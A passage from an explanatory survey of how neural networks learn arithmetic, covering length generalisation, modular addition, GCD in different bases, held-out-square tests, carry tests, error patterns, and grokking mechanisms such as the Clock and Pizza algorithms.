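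But training with 35-digit examples did not teach the network to multiply numbers of 6 to 34 digits, even though 35-digit numbers use all the same positions. When the extra examples had only even lengths, the network worked only for even lengths. With 500 examples spread over all lengths from 6 to 35, it scored over 95% at each length. Untrained positions are therefore only part of the problem. These networks also seem to have learned separate behaviour for each length, which is hard to reconcile with a single multiplication procedure.

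### When dropping digits does no harm

Some tasks don't depend on the leading digits. In addition modulo 100, the answer is the last two digits of the sum. For 11,234 + 15,678, only 34 and 78 matter, and the answer is 12. A network that ignores the leading digits is therefore right for operands of any length. The same holds for any modulus that divides 10<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of digits in training.

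For other moduli, Xu, Zhao and colleagues calculated how often a network with an absolute code should be right. If the network trained on four-digit numbers, it ignores the leading parts of two longer numbers and so drops 10,000*k* from their sum, where *k* is the total of the ignored parts. The answer is still right if 10,000*k* is a multiple of the modulus *p*. This happens when *k* is a multiple of *p*/*g*, where *g* is the greatest common divisor of *p* and 10,000, so the network should be right in about *g* out of every *p* cases.

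For modulus 150, *g* is 50, so the network should be right a third of the time. It gets 12,345 + 20,001 right because the leading digits it ignores, 1 and 2, add up to a multiple of 3. It gets 12,345 + 10,001 wrong because the leading digits add up to 2. The measured accuracies are close to the predictions.

| Modulus | Predicted for long operands | 4 digits (as in training) | 5 digits | 6 digits | 9 digits |
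|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 100% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 150 | 33.3% | 100% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 33.7% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 93.5% |
| 201 | 0.50% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The theory also predicts the zeros. With five-digit operands, *k* is the sum of two single digits, so it cannot reach 101. With six-digit operands, it can reach 101 but not 201.

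The networks for modulus 150 and modulus 101 do the same thing, although the first scores 33% and the second 0%. Without the theory, these scores could be mistaken for partial skill with longer numbers in the first network and none in the second. A perfect score on modulus 100 is equally weak evidence that a network can handle long numbers, since it only has to use two digits of each operand.

Earlier results fit the theory less well. In the experiments of Jelassi and colleagues, accuracy on modulus 100 with an absolute position encoding fell to 73.3% at ten digits and 21.3% at twenty. None of their networks, which had up to 14 layers, learned modulus 101, even for five-digit numbers. Either of two differences might explain the gap. Their networks produced all the digits of an answer at once, while those of Xu, Zhao and colleagues produced them one by one and trained on more examples.

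### How the base shapes what a network learns

The last digits of a number reveal some of its divisors, and the base determines which ones. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, but divisibility by 3 depends on every digit. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to give the greatest common divisor (GCD) of pairs of whole numbers up to a million, written in various bases. Charton found that what the models learned depended largely on which divisors the last digits revealed.

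| Base | Accuracy on random pairs | GCDs from 1 to 100 that the network gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

Bases 30 and 31 are almost the same size, but 30 is divisible by 2, 3 and 5 while 31 is prime. The performance of networks trained on Collatz sequences, which halve each even number and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1, depends strongly on the base.

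Three rules describe nearly all the answers:

1. All pairs with the same GCD get the same answer.
2. The GCDs that the network gets right are products of primes that divide the base.
3. For any other GCD, the answer is the largest of these correct GCDs that divides it.

A base-10 network outputs 5 for pairs whose greatest common divisor (GCD) is 15, and 1 for pairs whose GCD is 7. A base-2 network outputs 1 in both cases. In practice, the networks learned only those divisors that they could detect from about the last two digits.

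The rules also explain how the base-10 network can score 84.7% when it gets only 13 of the first 100 GCDs right. The chance that two random numbers have GCD *k* is 6/(π²*k*²), so small GCDs are by far the most common. A network that always answered 1 would score 61%, almost as much as the base-31 network. The chances of the GCDs that the base-10 network gets right add up to about 84%.

With much longer training, networks using large bases also learned some small primes that don't divide the base, so the second rule then has to include these primes. In base 1,000, accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds of 300,000 examples, after a long period without visible progress. Training on more small operands raised the number of correct GCDs in base 10 from 13 to 48. When large GCDs were also more common in training, every network with a base above 1,000 got at least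 87 GCDs right.

When every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common in training, the answers became unstable. A base-10 network answered 1 for all pairs with no common factor of 2 or 5, and one round later it mostly answered 11 or 19 for the same pairs. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 6%. The network had learned to sort pairs into groups, and any GCD in a group was about as good a guess as any other. In the earlier runs, the smallest GCD in each group was the most common, so the network settled on it.

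Charton describes the learned method as a kind of sieve, which splits the groups further each time the network learns a new prime. It is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm, the standard procedure, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder when divided by the smaller. The sieve gives exact answers for the divisors it covers, but the network has to learn each new prime separately. All the tests used numbers within the training range, so the study doesn't show how these networks would handle larger ones.

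### A binary code for continuous values

Digits can also represent measurements such as times. In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) scaled each value to between 0 and 1 and gave its binary digits to an ordinary network. The first digit stands for a half, the second for a quarter and so on, so 0.75 begins 11. They compared this encoding with a Fourier code, which represents *x* by sin 2π*x*, cos 2π*x*, sin 4π*x*, cos 4π*x* and so on, doubling the frequency with each pair.

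The networks trained on a repeating signal (a sine, triangle, sawtooth or square wave) at values below 0.7 and had to continue it from 0.7 to 1. No training value began with the binary digits 11, but some had a 1 as the first digit and others had a 1 as the second. The test therefore covered mostly new combinations of familiar digits.

| Cycles between 0 and 1 | Fourier code | Binary code |
|---|---|---|
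| 24 | continued all four signals, slightly better | continued all four signals |
| about 22.63 | failed on all four | continued all four, least reliably the triangle |
| 17 | degraded, varied widely between seeds | degraded, varied widely between seeds |

A network that received the plain magnitude could not fit the signals even inside the training range.

Powell and colleagues do not propose a mechanism, but part of the pattern follows from the codes. In binary, 0.8 and 0.3 differ only in the first digit, and in the Fourier code they differ only in the first pair. A signal with 24 cycles repeats every 0.5, so it has the same value at 0.8 and 0.3. A network could therefore succeed by ignoring the first part of the code and reusing what it learned at 0.3, much as a network can ignore leading digits in addition modulo 100. This shortcut fails with 17 cycles, because half the range then contains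 eight and a half cycles and a sine has opposite signs at 0.8 and 0.3. It also gives wrong values at 22.63 cycles, where the binary code still worked, so that result needs another explanation.

The evidence comes from one network design and from artificial signals that depend on one variable and repeat exactly. The code can also only represent values below 1. Scaling the data down makes room for later values, but the training values must still go past 0.5, or the first binary digit will always be 0 and its weights will never change. The method can therefore at most double the range. Powell and colleagues recommend training up to at least 0.7, which allows an extension of about 43%.

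## Tests that remove a block of numbers from training

A network may fail on an unseen operand simply because training never adjusted the weights for one of its symbols. To avoid this, experimenters can keep every number in training but remove a block of operand pairs, such as every sum with both operands between 40 and 60. The number 42 still occurs in sums such as 42 + 17 and 88 + 42, so its symbols are not new. The removed sums are still much less like the training examples than the test sums in a random split are, because their neighbours are removed too.

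### What each way of adding predicts

Removing every sum in which both numbers are from 40 to 60 takes 441 (21 × 21) of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 out of training. The sum at the centre of this block, 50 + 50, is 11 steps from the nearest training sums, such as 39 + 50 and 61 + 50. Networks that have learned different ways of adding should perform differently on the removed sums.

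| What the network learned | Random split | Removed square |
|---|---|---|
| A table of the training sums | wrong | wrong |
| Estimates from the few nearest sums | mostly right | right near the edges, wrong in the middle |
| A smooth surface through the values | right | right |
| Unit rules, separately for each column | right | wrong on 400 of the 441 sums |
| Unit rules shared by all columns | right | wrong on 180 of the 441 sums |

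Because addition is so regular, a network can pass this test by fitting a smooth surface to the sums on either side of the gap, without following any procedure. For example, 39 + 50 = 89 and 61 + 50 = 111 average to 100, the right answer for 50 + 50. Gray avoided this problem by hiding a case of XOR for which similar cases provably give the wrong answer, but there is no such guarantee for addition.

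The unit rules fail because the square contains every sum in which both tens digits are 4 or 5, so training never adds two of these digits together in the tens column. A network that learns each column separately therefore has no rule for these pairs. A network that shares its rules between columns can learn 4 + 4 from the units column, in sums such as 14 + 24. But the units column never receives a carry, so training never includes 4 + 4, 4 + 5, 5 + 4 or 5 + 5 with an incoming carry. These are four of the 200 unit rules, and 180 of the removed sums need one of them.

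### The holes that Hu and colleagues found

Hu and colleagues call this test Leave-Square-Out. They applied it to GPT-2, which they trained further on five tasks, one at a time.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Addition of numbers from 0 to 99 | 42 + 57 = 99 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 60 + 70 gives 17 |
| Addition in base 9 | 1 + 8 = 10 |
| The linear function *a* + 2*b* + 3 | 10 and 20 give 53 |
| A word problem about chickens and rabbits | 10 heads and 28 legs give 4 rabbits and 6 chickens |

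GPT-2 scored perfectly on random splits in all five tasks. When a square of problems was removed from training instead, the network got problems near the square's edges right but failed in the middle, even though the training set had grown from 70% to over 95% of the data. A network with separate rules for each column should fail on 40 + 41, at the edge, as surely as on 50 + 50, so the pattern fits estimates from nearby sums better.

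They then varied the conditions.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Squares with sides of 20, 30 and 40 | accuracy falls as the square grows |
| A square with a side of 10 | 100%, no hole |
| Three squares of random size and position | holes in all three |
| Operands up to 199 or 499, with the square enlarged to match | hole remains |
| GPT-2-medium, nearly three times as large | generally better on the larger squares, but the hole remains |
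| GPT-2 without its earlier training on text, in base 9 | over 98% on a random split, hole remains |
| Extra copies of the numbers that the square had made rarer | hole remains |

The last change rules out the possibility that the network failed because 40 to 60 had become rare in training. The small square does little to distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that the hole should vanish. Every sum in the square has a training sum close by, and every unit rule also remains in training. For instance, 41 + 49 still supplies 4 + 4 with a carry.

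Hu and colleagues' method of measuring accuracy probably makes the holes look somewhat deeper. They sampled ten answers per problem at temperature 1, so the model gave each answer with the probability it assigned to it. A model that assigns 60% probability to the right answer scores about 60% on that problem, but it would score 100% if it always gave its most likely answer.

### Larger models and familiar digits

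Using a large model was not enough to fix this failure. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, was trained from random weights on base-9 addition of numbers below 100. It scored 92% on a random split but 30.2% in the removed square.

The version that had already learned from text showed no obvious hole, and its errors lay along diagonal bands in both the training region and the square. On numbers longer than any in this training, its accuracy was 91.88% with four digits, 74.14% with five and 51.46% with six. When Hu and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA, the hole came back, although the model still learned the training sums almost perfectly. They conclude that the model had gained habits suited to ordinary digits from its earlier training, rather than a general ability to find rules. The result supports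 that, but it also means that a hole can depend on what a model had already learned about the symbols.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, is the hardest case for Hu and colleagues' account. They removed a 300-by-300 square from the training set of base-9 sums of numbers below 700. The model scored 97.51% inside the square, compared with 99.98% on a random split, and its errors clustered in a small area. They take this cluster as proof that the model still relies on cases. Yet the middle of the square is about 150 steps from any training sum, and the model got nearly all of the square right. For most of these sums, it must have used distant cases, earlier knowledge of addition or something closer to a rule.

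### Triangles where a carry is missing

In another version of the experiment, GPT-2 wrote down each column's addition before giving the answer, which changed the shape of the region where it failed. When the square removed from training had a side of 20, GPT-2 got almost every answer wrong in two triangular parts of the square and most of the rest right.

The smaller triangle contains 47 + 48. Solving it means adding 7 + 8 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4 + 4 + 1 to get 9. No training example contains 4 + 4 + 1. The network gets 42 + 43 right because that sum needs only 4 + 4 in the tens column, which appears many times in training. The larger triangle contains 57 + 58, and Hu and colleagues point out that training never adds 5 and 5 in the tens column.

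They conclude that the network recites unit rules it has seen and cannot extend them. That is a fair description, but it doesn't mean the network is looking up memorised sums. Their criterion for following rules requires a training set that covers the unit rules, and this one lacks 4 + 4 + 1. A program that carried out column addition perfectly from a stored list of rules would also fail on 47 + 48 if its list lacked that rule.

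The larger triangle fits this defence less well. Its long side runs along the line where the carry into the hundreds begins, so it seems to include sums such as 52 + 53. In the tens column, these need only 5 + 5 with no incoming carry, a step that training contains in the units column. The network apparently did not transfer it to the tens. Missing rules also do not explain why, with a side of 10, the networks that wrote out steps did worse than those that answered directly.

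### Networks trained long past memorisation

Some networks fit all their training problems early and get new ones right only much later, which researchers call grokking. Earlier studies of modular addition found that such networks place the numbers around a circle and add them as angles, which looks like a general method.

Hu and colleagues repeated one of these set-ups with addition modulo 59, training for 20,000 epochs. On a random split with 80% of the pairs in training, the network reached 100% accuracy. They then removed a square with a side of 16, about 8% of the pairs, and trained five networks. Accuracy on the square rose after the networks had fitted the training set, but it stayed well below the training accuracy, and all five networks had holes. These networks give each number its own token, so removing the square does not remove any digit rules. The result is therefore better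 evidence than the decimal experiments that a network can need nearby cases to learn a method that seems general.

### A milder result with binary numbers

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, removed a much larger share of the data and found much less damage. They trained a transformer with about 701,000 weights from scratch to add or multiply numbers from 0 to 127. Each operand had seven binary digits, and the network wrote its answer starting with the units digit. They tested it on three different quarters of the 16,384 pairs.

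Each test removed a quarter of the operand pairs from training. In the first, the quarter was chosen at random. In the second, it was a value block, in which both operands lay between 32 and 95. In the third, it was a token block, made up of the pairs whose written digits differed in the fewest places from 1010101 and 0101010. The same tests were run on nanoGPT, a small transformer of the same general type as GPT-2.

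| Test set | Addition | Multiplication | Addition, nanoGPT | Multiplication, nanoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | about 100% |
| Token block | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Value block | 93.7% | 94.3% | 82.0% | 80.6% |

Maltoni and Ferrara infer that the network converts the digits into a magnitude (encoding), computes with magnitudes (regression) and converts the result back into digits (decoding). On this account, the token block does little harm because its pairs are scattered in value, so the network can interpolate between the training pairs around them. The value block, by contrast, removes one connected region of magnitudes.

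The two blocks also differ in whether training includes their pairs with the operands swapped, which confounds the comparison. The value block contains the swapped version of each of its pairs, so training has none of them. The token block contains only pairs that differ from its centre in at most six digits. Swapping the operands at the centre changes all 14 digits, so the swapped version of any pair in the block differs from the centre in at least eight digits and stays in training. A network that had learned only that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* would therefore do much better on the token block than on the value block.

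*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) found that 798 to 827 of the 2,494 test pairs in a random split of addition modulo 61 had their mirror image in training. To control for this, it compared that split with one in which no test pair had its mirror image in training.

The accuracies also don't fully fit the regression account. A gap in the training numbers should hurt multiplication more than addition, because products form a curved surface and sums a flat one. But in the main network, accuracy fell by 4.6 points for multiplication and 6.3 for addition.

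### Random answers and internal values

As a control, Maltoni and Ferrara kept the operands but replaced the answers with random digits, so the network could only memorise them. After 1,000 epochs it had learned 87.8% of its training examples, and it made no progress on the others. It had learned real addition in under 50 epochs. This difference is good evidence that the network did not learn addition by storing each sum separately. It is weaker evidence that the network did not estimate answers from similar cases, because random answers remove the regularity that such estimates depend on.

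Another of their reasons for doubting simple interpolation between written inputs was that changing one digit can change the whole answer. Replacing 1 + 126 with 1 + 127 changes one binary digit of the input and all eight digits of the output, from 01111111 to 10000000.

To look for magnitudes inside the network, the researchers took the 128 sums of a number with itself and measured how far apart the network's internal activity was for each pair. They compared these distances with the differences in written digits and in value. In the first layer of the part that writes the answer, the distances had a correlation of 0.964 with the digit differences and 0.246 with the value differences. The correlations were 0.610 and 0.889 in the third layer, and 0.962 and 0.450 in the sixth. The rise and fall in the correlation with value was less clear for multiplication.

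A linear probe could read the sum from the third layer with a typical error of 0.28. Removing the directions that the probe used reduced accuracy on addition from 100% to 0.13%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 100%.

The intervention shows that the network depends on this information, but it is less certain whether the network represents the answer as a magnitude. The value of a binary number is a weighted sum of its digits, so a linear probe could also recover the value from a network that represented each digit separately. Removing what the probe used would then damage those digits.

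### Why the two studies differ

The value block is harder than Hu's square because it is larger, with its middle 32 steps from the nearest training value. But it is also easier in one way, because the remaining training pairs still contain all the unit rules of binary addition, in every column that can need them. Even a network that learned each column separately should score 100%.

The binary failure is milder but in one way more informative. Removing the decimal square from training removes some of the facts that column addition needs, so a network could fail there because it lacks those facts or because it hasn't learned the procedure. Removing the binary block removes none of these facts, yet the network still got 6.3% of the sums wrong and nanoGPT got 18% wrong, so neither can have been carrying out column addition reliably.

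An average error rate also doesn't show whether the errors are clustered. At 6.3%, about 258 of the 4,096 sums are wrong, enough to fill a 16-by-16 square in the middle of the block. Other differences probably contributed to the gap between the studies' results. Maltoni and Ferrara always took the network's most likely next digit, and their network read every digit separately in a fixed position. GPT-2 can read a two-digit number as a single token, in which case the tens and units digits are not separate in its input.

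Architecture can also affect how well a model handles the missing block. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) changed a transformer so that part of the input to each attention step, where positions exchange information, passes through sines and cosines. They repeated Leave-Square-Out on addition modulo 113 and on *a* + 2*b* + 3, comparing the altered model with a standard one, OLMo-1B. Both have about a billion weights, and both learned the training pairs almost perfectly. OLMo-1B's accuracy dropped to nearly zero in the middle of the square, while the altered model had no obvious hole.

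Dong and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to learn rules. But periodic functions suit modular addition, and a smooth or periodic surface fitted to the values would fill in the square just as a rule would. The test included no operands outside the training range, where it would be easier to tell a fitted surface from a rule. The models had also seen different amounts of text before the experiment.

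### When a procedure fails the test

Shintani measured directly how often removing a block makes a correct procedure fail. One program assembled answers from the unit rules in the training sums. It passed on a random split but failed on others. A second version could also use each rule with its two digits swapped.

| Removed from training | Program | Program with swapped digits |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of sums | 100% | 100% |
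| Certain pairs of units digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| Certain combinations of tens digits and carry | 0% | 70.1% |
| Sustained carries | 0% | 0% |
| Sums with the operands in one order | 9.1% | 100% |

A network that scored 0% on one of the three splits where the program also scored 0% might have memorised a table of answers, or it might be doing exactly what the program does. Experimenters can run such a program on their own split before they train anything. If the program passes, removing that block of numbers is a much better way to tell these two possibilities apart.

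### Tests built around carries

Experimenters can also test a network on problems that random sampling rarely produces. Problems with long carries are a common choice, and *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) measures carry length by the longest run of columns whose two digits add up to 9. With its 32-digit operands, only about one random problem in 4,000 has a run of five or more such columns, so an ordinary test set of 10,000 would contain two or three. The study therefore adds 500 problems for each minimum run length.

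A long chain of carries need not be hard for a network that writes the units first, because it can work out each carry from the column it has just written. Where the digits in a column add up to 9, an answer digit of 0 means that a carry came in and moves on to the next column, and a 9 means that there was no carry. The same problem is much harder for a network that writes the leading digit first.

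Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers on sums of two, three or four random numbers below 1,000, with the units digit of the answer written first. They then tested three unusual kinds of sum.

| Test | Example | 2 operands | 3 operands | 4 operands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry in every column | 999 + 999 | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
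| Operands that differ only in the units | 314 + 316 + 311 + 319 | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Answers within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 890 + 109 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

Only about one random four-operand sum in 9,400 has the largest carry in every column, so 95.17% is a respectable score. The two-operand figures are weaker evidence because only a million such sums exist, and training may have included many of the test problems. These tests cover parts of the range with few training examples, not parts deliberately removed from training.

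Random training data can include so few examples from part of the range that the effect is almost the same as removing that part. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to sort lists of four numbers drawn at random from 0 to 9,999. It sorted new random lists perfectly, but scored below 10% on lists where every number has a different length, such as 15, 4, 5303, 920. Only about two in 100,000 random lists are of this kind.

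Constructed carry tests can also be too easy. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a language model on several kinds of carry. All three scored highest (96.8% to 100%) when a carry ran through every column, and lowest (65.6% to 73.8%) on digits that suggested a long carry without producing one. A model could get the regular pattern of a carry in every column right by always carrying, so a useful carry test needs both kinds of problem.

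*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) gives better evidence that carries themselves cause difficulty. Networks learned to compute 3*n* + 1 for odd numbers in different bases, and bases divisible by 3 needed the fewest training numbers. When the experimenters changed the task to 5*n* + 1, bases divisible by 5 became the easy ones, and bases 6 and 12 became as hard as 8 and 16. The easy bases changed with the carries, so the difficulty did not come from the bases themselves. In bases 8 and 16, accuracy on odd numbers also fell as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew, although the paper describes this result as exploratory.

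### What the wrong answers look like

The size and position of an error can distinguish between explanations that predict the same score. A missed carry makes a sum wrong by exactly 10, 100 or another power of ten. A network that ignores the thousands digit is wrong by a multiple of 1,000. A network that estimates from similar sums should be wrong by small amounts that need not be powers of ten.

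Zhao and colleagues found the last pattern while their four-operand networks were still learning. The errors formed a bell curve around the right answer, and its width shrank from several hundred to about 20 during training. The networks also learned the thousands digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. This is the reverse of column addition, and it suggests that the networks make a rough estimate that training gradually refines. The same networks ended with over 97% accuracy on random sums, so a nearly perfect final score doesn't show how a network reached it.

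Their sorting networks made a different kind of mistake, joining the beginning of one number to the end of the other. Given 6589 and 6682, for example, a network might write 6582 and 6689. The error rate was 6.63% when sorting by the hundreds digits and sorting by the units digits would give opposite orders, and 3.61% when the orders agreed. These errors suggest that the network handles digits separately and sometimes assembles them wrongly.

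Shintani used the types of error, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden, to decide what to repair next. In two-digit addition, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if there is a carry and 0 otherwise. Even after the network had learned the three-digit layout, it still treated that digit as a carry marker in real three-digit sums and got almost none of them right. Training on examples aimed at this mistake reversed the preference, but training on the same amount of extra ordinary data did not. After further repairs to a larger version, 95% to 97% of the wrong answers that began with the right two digits were wrong only in the tens. Those tens digits tended to be too low when the column produced no carry and too high when it did.

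The errors can even suggest a different explanation from the one the experimenters chose. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B from scratch on base-9 sums of numbers below 700, with a square from 280 to 420 removed. In base 9, the model correctly answered 788 to 400 + 388, but it answered 500 to 400 + 400, which should be 800. For 400 + 401, 400 + 402 and 400 + 403, it gave 501, 502 and 503. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model relying on similar cases, because 388 and 400 are neighbours in base 9.

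But the nearby sums have answers close to 800, so an estimate based on them should not be 500. In base 9 the removed square runs from 341 to 516, which includes every number that begins with 4. The model therefore never added 4 and 4 in the leading column during training, and this is the only pair of leading digits that the square removes completely. The model usually failed exactly when both operands began with 4, and in these examples its other digits were right. A missing unit rule in one column would produce this pattern. The model had seen 4 + 4 in the other columns but did not apply it in the leading one, so it had not learned a procedure that works in every column, but it was not looking up whole sums either.

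## What has been found inside networks that do arithmetic

Different calculations can produce the same wrong answers, so errors alone rarely show how a network adds. Researchers have therefore examined the internals of trained networks, or inferred their methods from very large numbers of answers. Small transformers trained on modular addition turn numbers into angles. Language models combine many partial rules about the operands and the answer. Transformers trained on a task with loops learned a separate formula for each number of repetitions. None of these methods is a table of stored answers or column addition, and they fail on different kinds of unseen operand.

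### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with a separate token for each number from 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training sums right, but its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

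### Adding by angles

The network adds numbers by adding angles, as on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, each number's angle is a multiple of 30°. Adding 10 and 3 means adding 300° and 90° to get 390°, which points the same way as 30°, so the answer is 1.

The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, not with the angle itself. Its calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding of *a* supplies cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and the embedding of *b* supplies cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, called the frequency.
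2. The middle of the network multiplies these values and combines the products. This gives cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*). The answer with the highest score wins.

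On the clock, 10 has cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 3 has cosine 0 and sine 1. The second step gives 0.866 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°. In the third step, the answer 1 scores 0.866² + 0.5² = 1. The answers 0 and 2 each score 0.866, and 7, which is opposite 1 on the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.9985. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. An answer that is off by 8 scores almost 1 on frequency 14 but −0.99 on frequency 35, and its total is only 1.4.

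Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights as well as in the outputs. The embeddings contained six of 56 possible frequencies, and later layers used five of them. For 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer, a formula with one frequency accounted for at least 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing those units with their formulas did not change the accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The evidence from the weights is important because a table of stored sums can pass some tests of this kind.

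### How rotation replaces the memorised sums

Nanda and colleagues tracked two more losses during training to find out when the network learned this method. The first was the loss on the training sums with the five frequencies removed from the output, which shows how well the network does without rotation. The second was the loss with only those frequencies kept.

| Epochs | What happened in the network |
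|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It learned the training sums without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The training sums came to depend on the five frequencies, but test loss stayed high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised sums faded and test loss fell suddenly |

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, seems to drive the change from memorisation to rotation. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some other regulariser, the networks did not grok. When the training set was large enough, training and test loss fell together, without the delay seen in grokking.

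For most of the middle period, the network contained much of a general method but still failed the test. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other mathematical groups, attributes the failure to noise from the memorised sums, which obscured the general method's answers until weight decay removed the memorised sums.

Networks can lose their accuracy on unseen pairs after grokking. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, networks grokked and later lost test accuracy under all nine tested settings of Muon, a newer training method. In the worst case, accuracy fell to 0.78%. In five collapsed networks, a new linear output layer fitted only to training examples restored accuracy on unseen pairs to at least 98.2%. These networks still contained the information about the sum, but their old output layers no longer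 decoded it correctly.

### A different calculation on the same circle

Finding numbers arranged in a circle does not show which calculation a network uses. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar networks on addition modulo 59. One was a standard transformer and used the rotation method, which they call Clock. The other had constant attention, so it had no easy way to multiply its inputs. It also arranged the numbers in circles, but used a method they call Pizza.

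The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3 on a clock, the midpoint is at 15°, and doubling this gives 30°, the position of 1, which is the answer. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, and ReLU units can do that without multiplying the inputs.

The method is weak when the midpoint is close to the centre. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is zero for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the network can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

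Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by reducing the embeddings to a single circle. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain differences between the operands, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the Pizza network's accuracy rose to 91.4%, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on the others. Small changes in a network's width or attention strength were enough to switch it from one method to the other.

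*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of a more general one, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, a number's remainders for several suitable divisors determine the number, if it is smaller than the product of the divisors. The prime 113 has no useful divisors, but a frequency can serve a similar purpose. Frequency 14 completes a cycle about every eight numbers, so it narrows the answer to candidates roughly eight apart. Other frequencies give candidates with different spacings, and only the right answer is in every set.

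The method also appears in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same periodic features in an image-generating network that received the numbers as pictures.

Multiplication looked like an exception at first. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies about equally. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to looking for waves over the numbers in their usual order. For a prime modulus, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 4 is 3<sup>4</sup>, so 2 × 4 is 3<sup>6</sup>, which is 1. If the numbers are placed around the circle in order of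 their exponents (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5), multiplication is also a rotation, and only a few frequencies remain.

### Whether rotation counts as a procedure

Rotation needs far fewer stored facts than a table. The network has to learn where each of the 113 numbers sits on each circle, and the same calculation then covers all 12,769 pairs. With 30% of the pairs in training, each number occurs in about 68 training sums, which is plenty for learning its position. The network should therefore answer every unseen pair correctly.

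If 57 never appeared as an operand in training, its embedding would never move to the correct angle, and weight decay would shrink it towards zero. The rest of the network could still add angles, but it would receive none for 57.

A new modulus would be worse, because every angle is a multiple of 360°/113. Changing the modulus to 127 changes every angle except zero, and the numbers from 113 to 126 have no tokens. Nanda and colleagues found grokking with other prime moduli, but trained a new network for each. Even another operation with the same modulus can require new embeddings. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, networks that started with embeddings learned for addition failed to grok multiplication, although networks with fixed random embeddings succeeded. Multiplication puts the numbers in a different order on the circle,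 which would explain the failure.

Rotation is a real calculation but not a procedure, because it works only for a fixed set of numbers, and the network must learn each one individually. This limitation matters less in modular addition, where the operands always come from a fixed set.

Hu and colleagues found that networks trained on addition modulo 59 with a square of pairs left out made errors in that square. Exact rotation should work on unseen pairs, so it doesn't explain these errors. Pizza doesn't explain them well either, because its weak spots lie along diagonals, where the difference between the operands is constant. The networks may not have fully switched to rotation, or they may have learned the angles too inaccurately for the sums in the square.

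### Partial rules in language models

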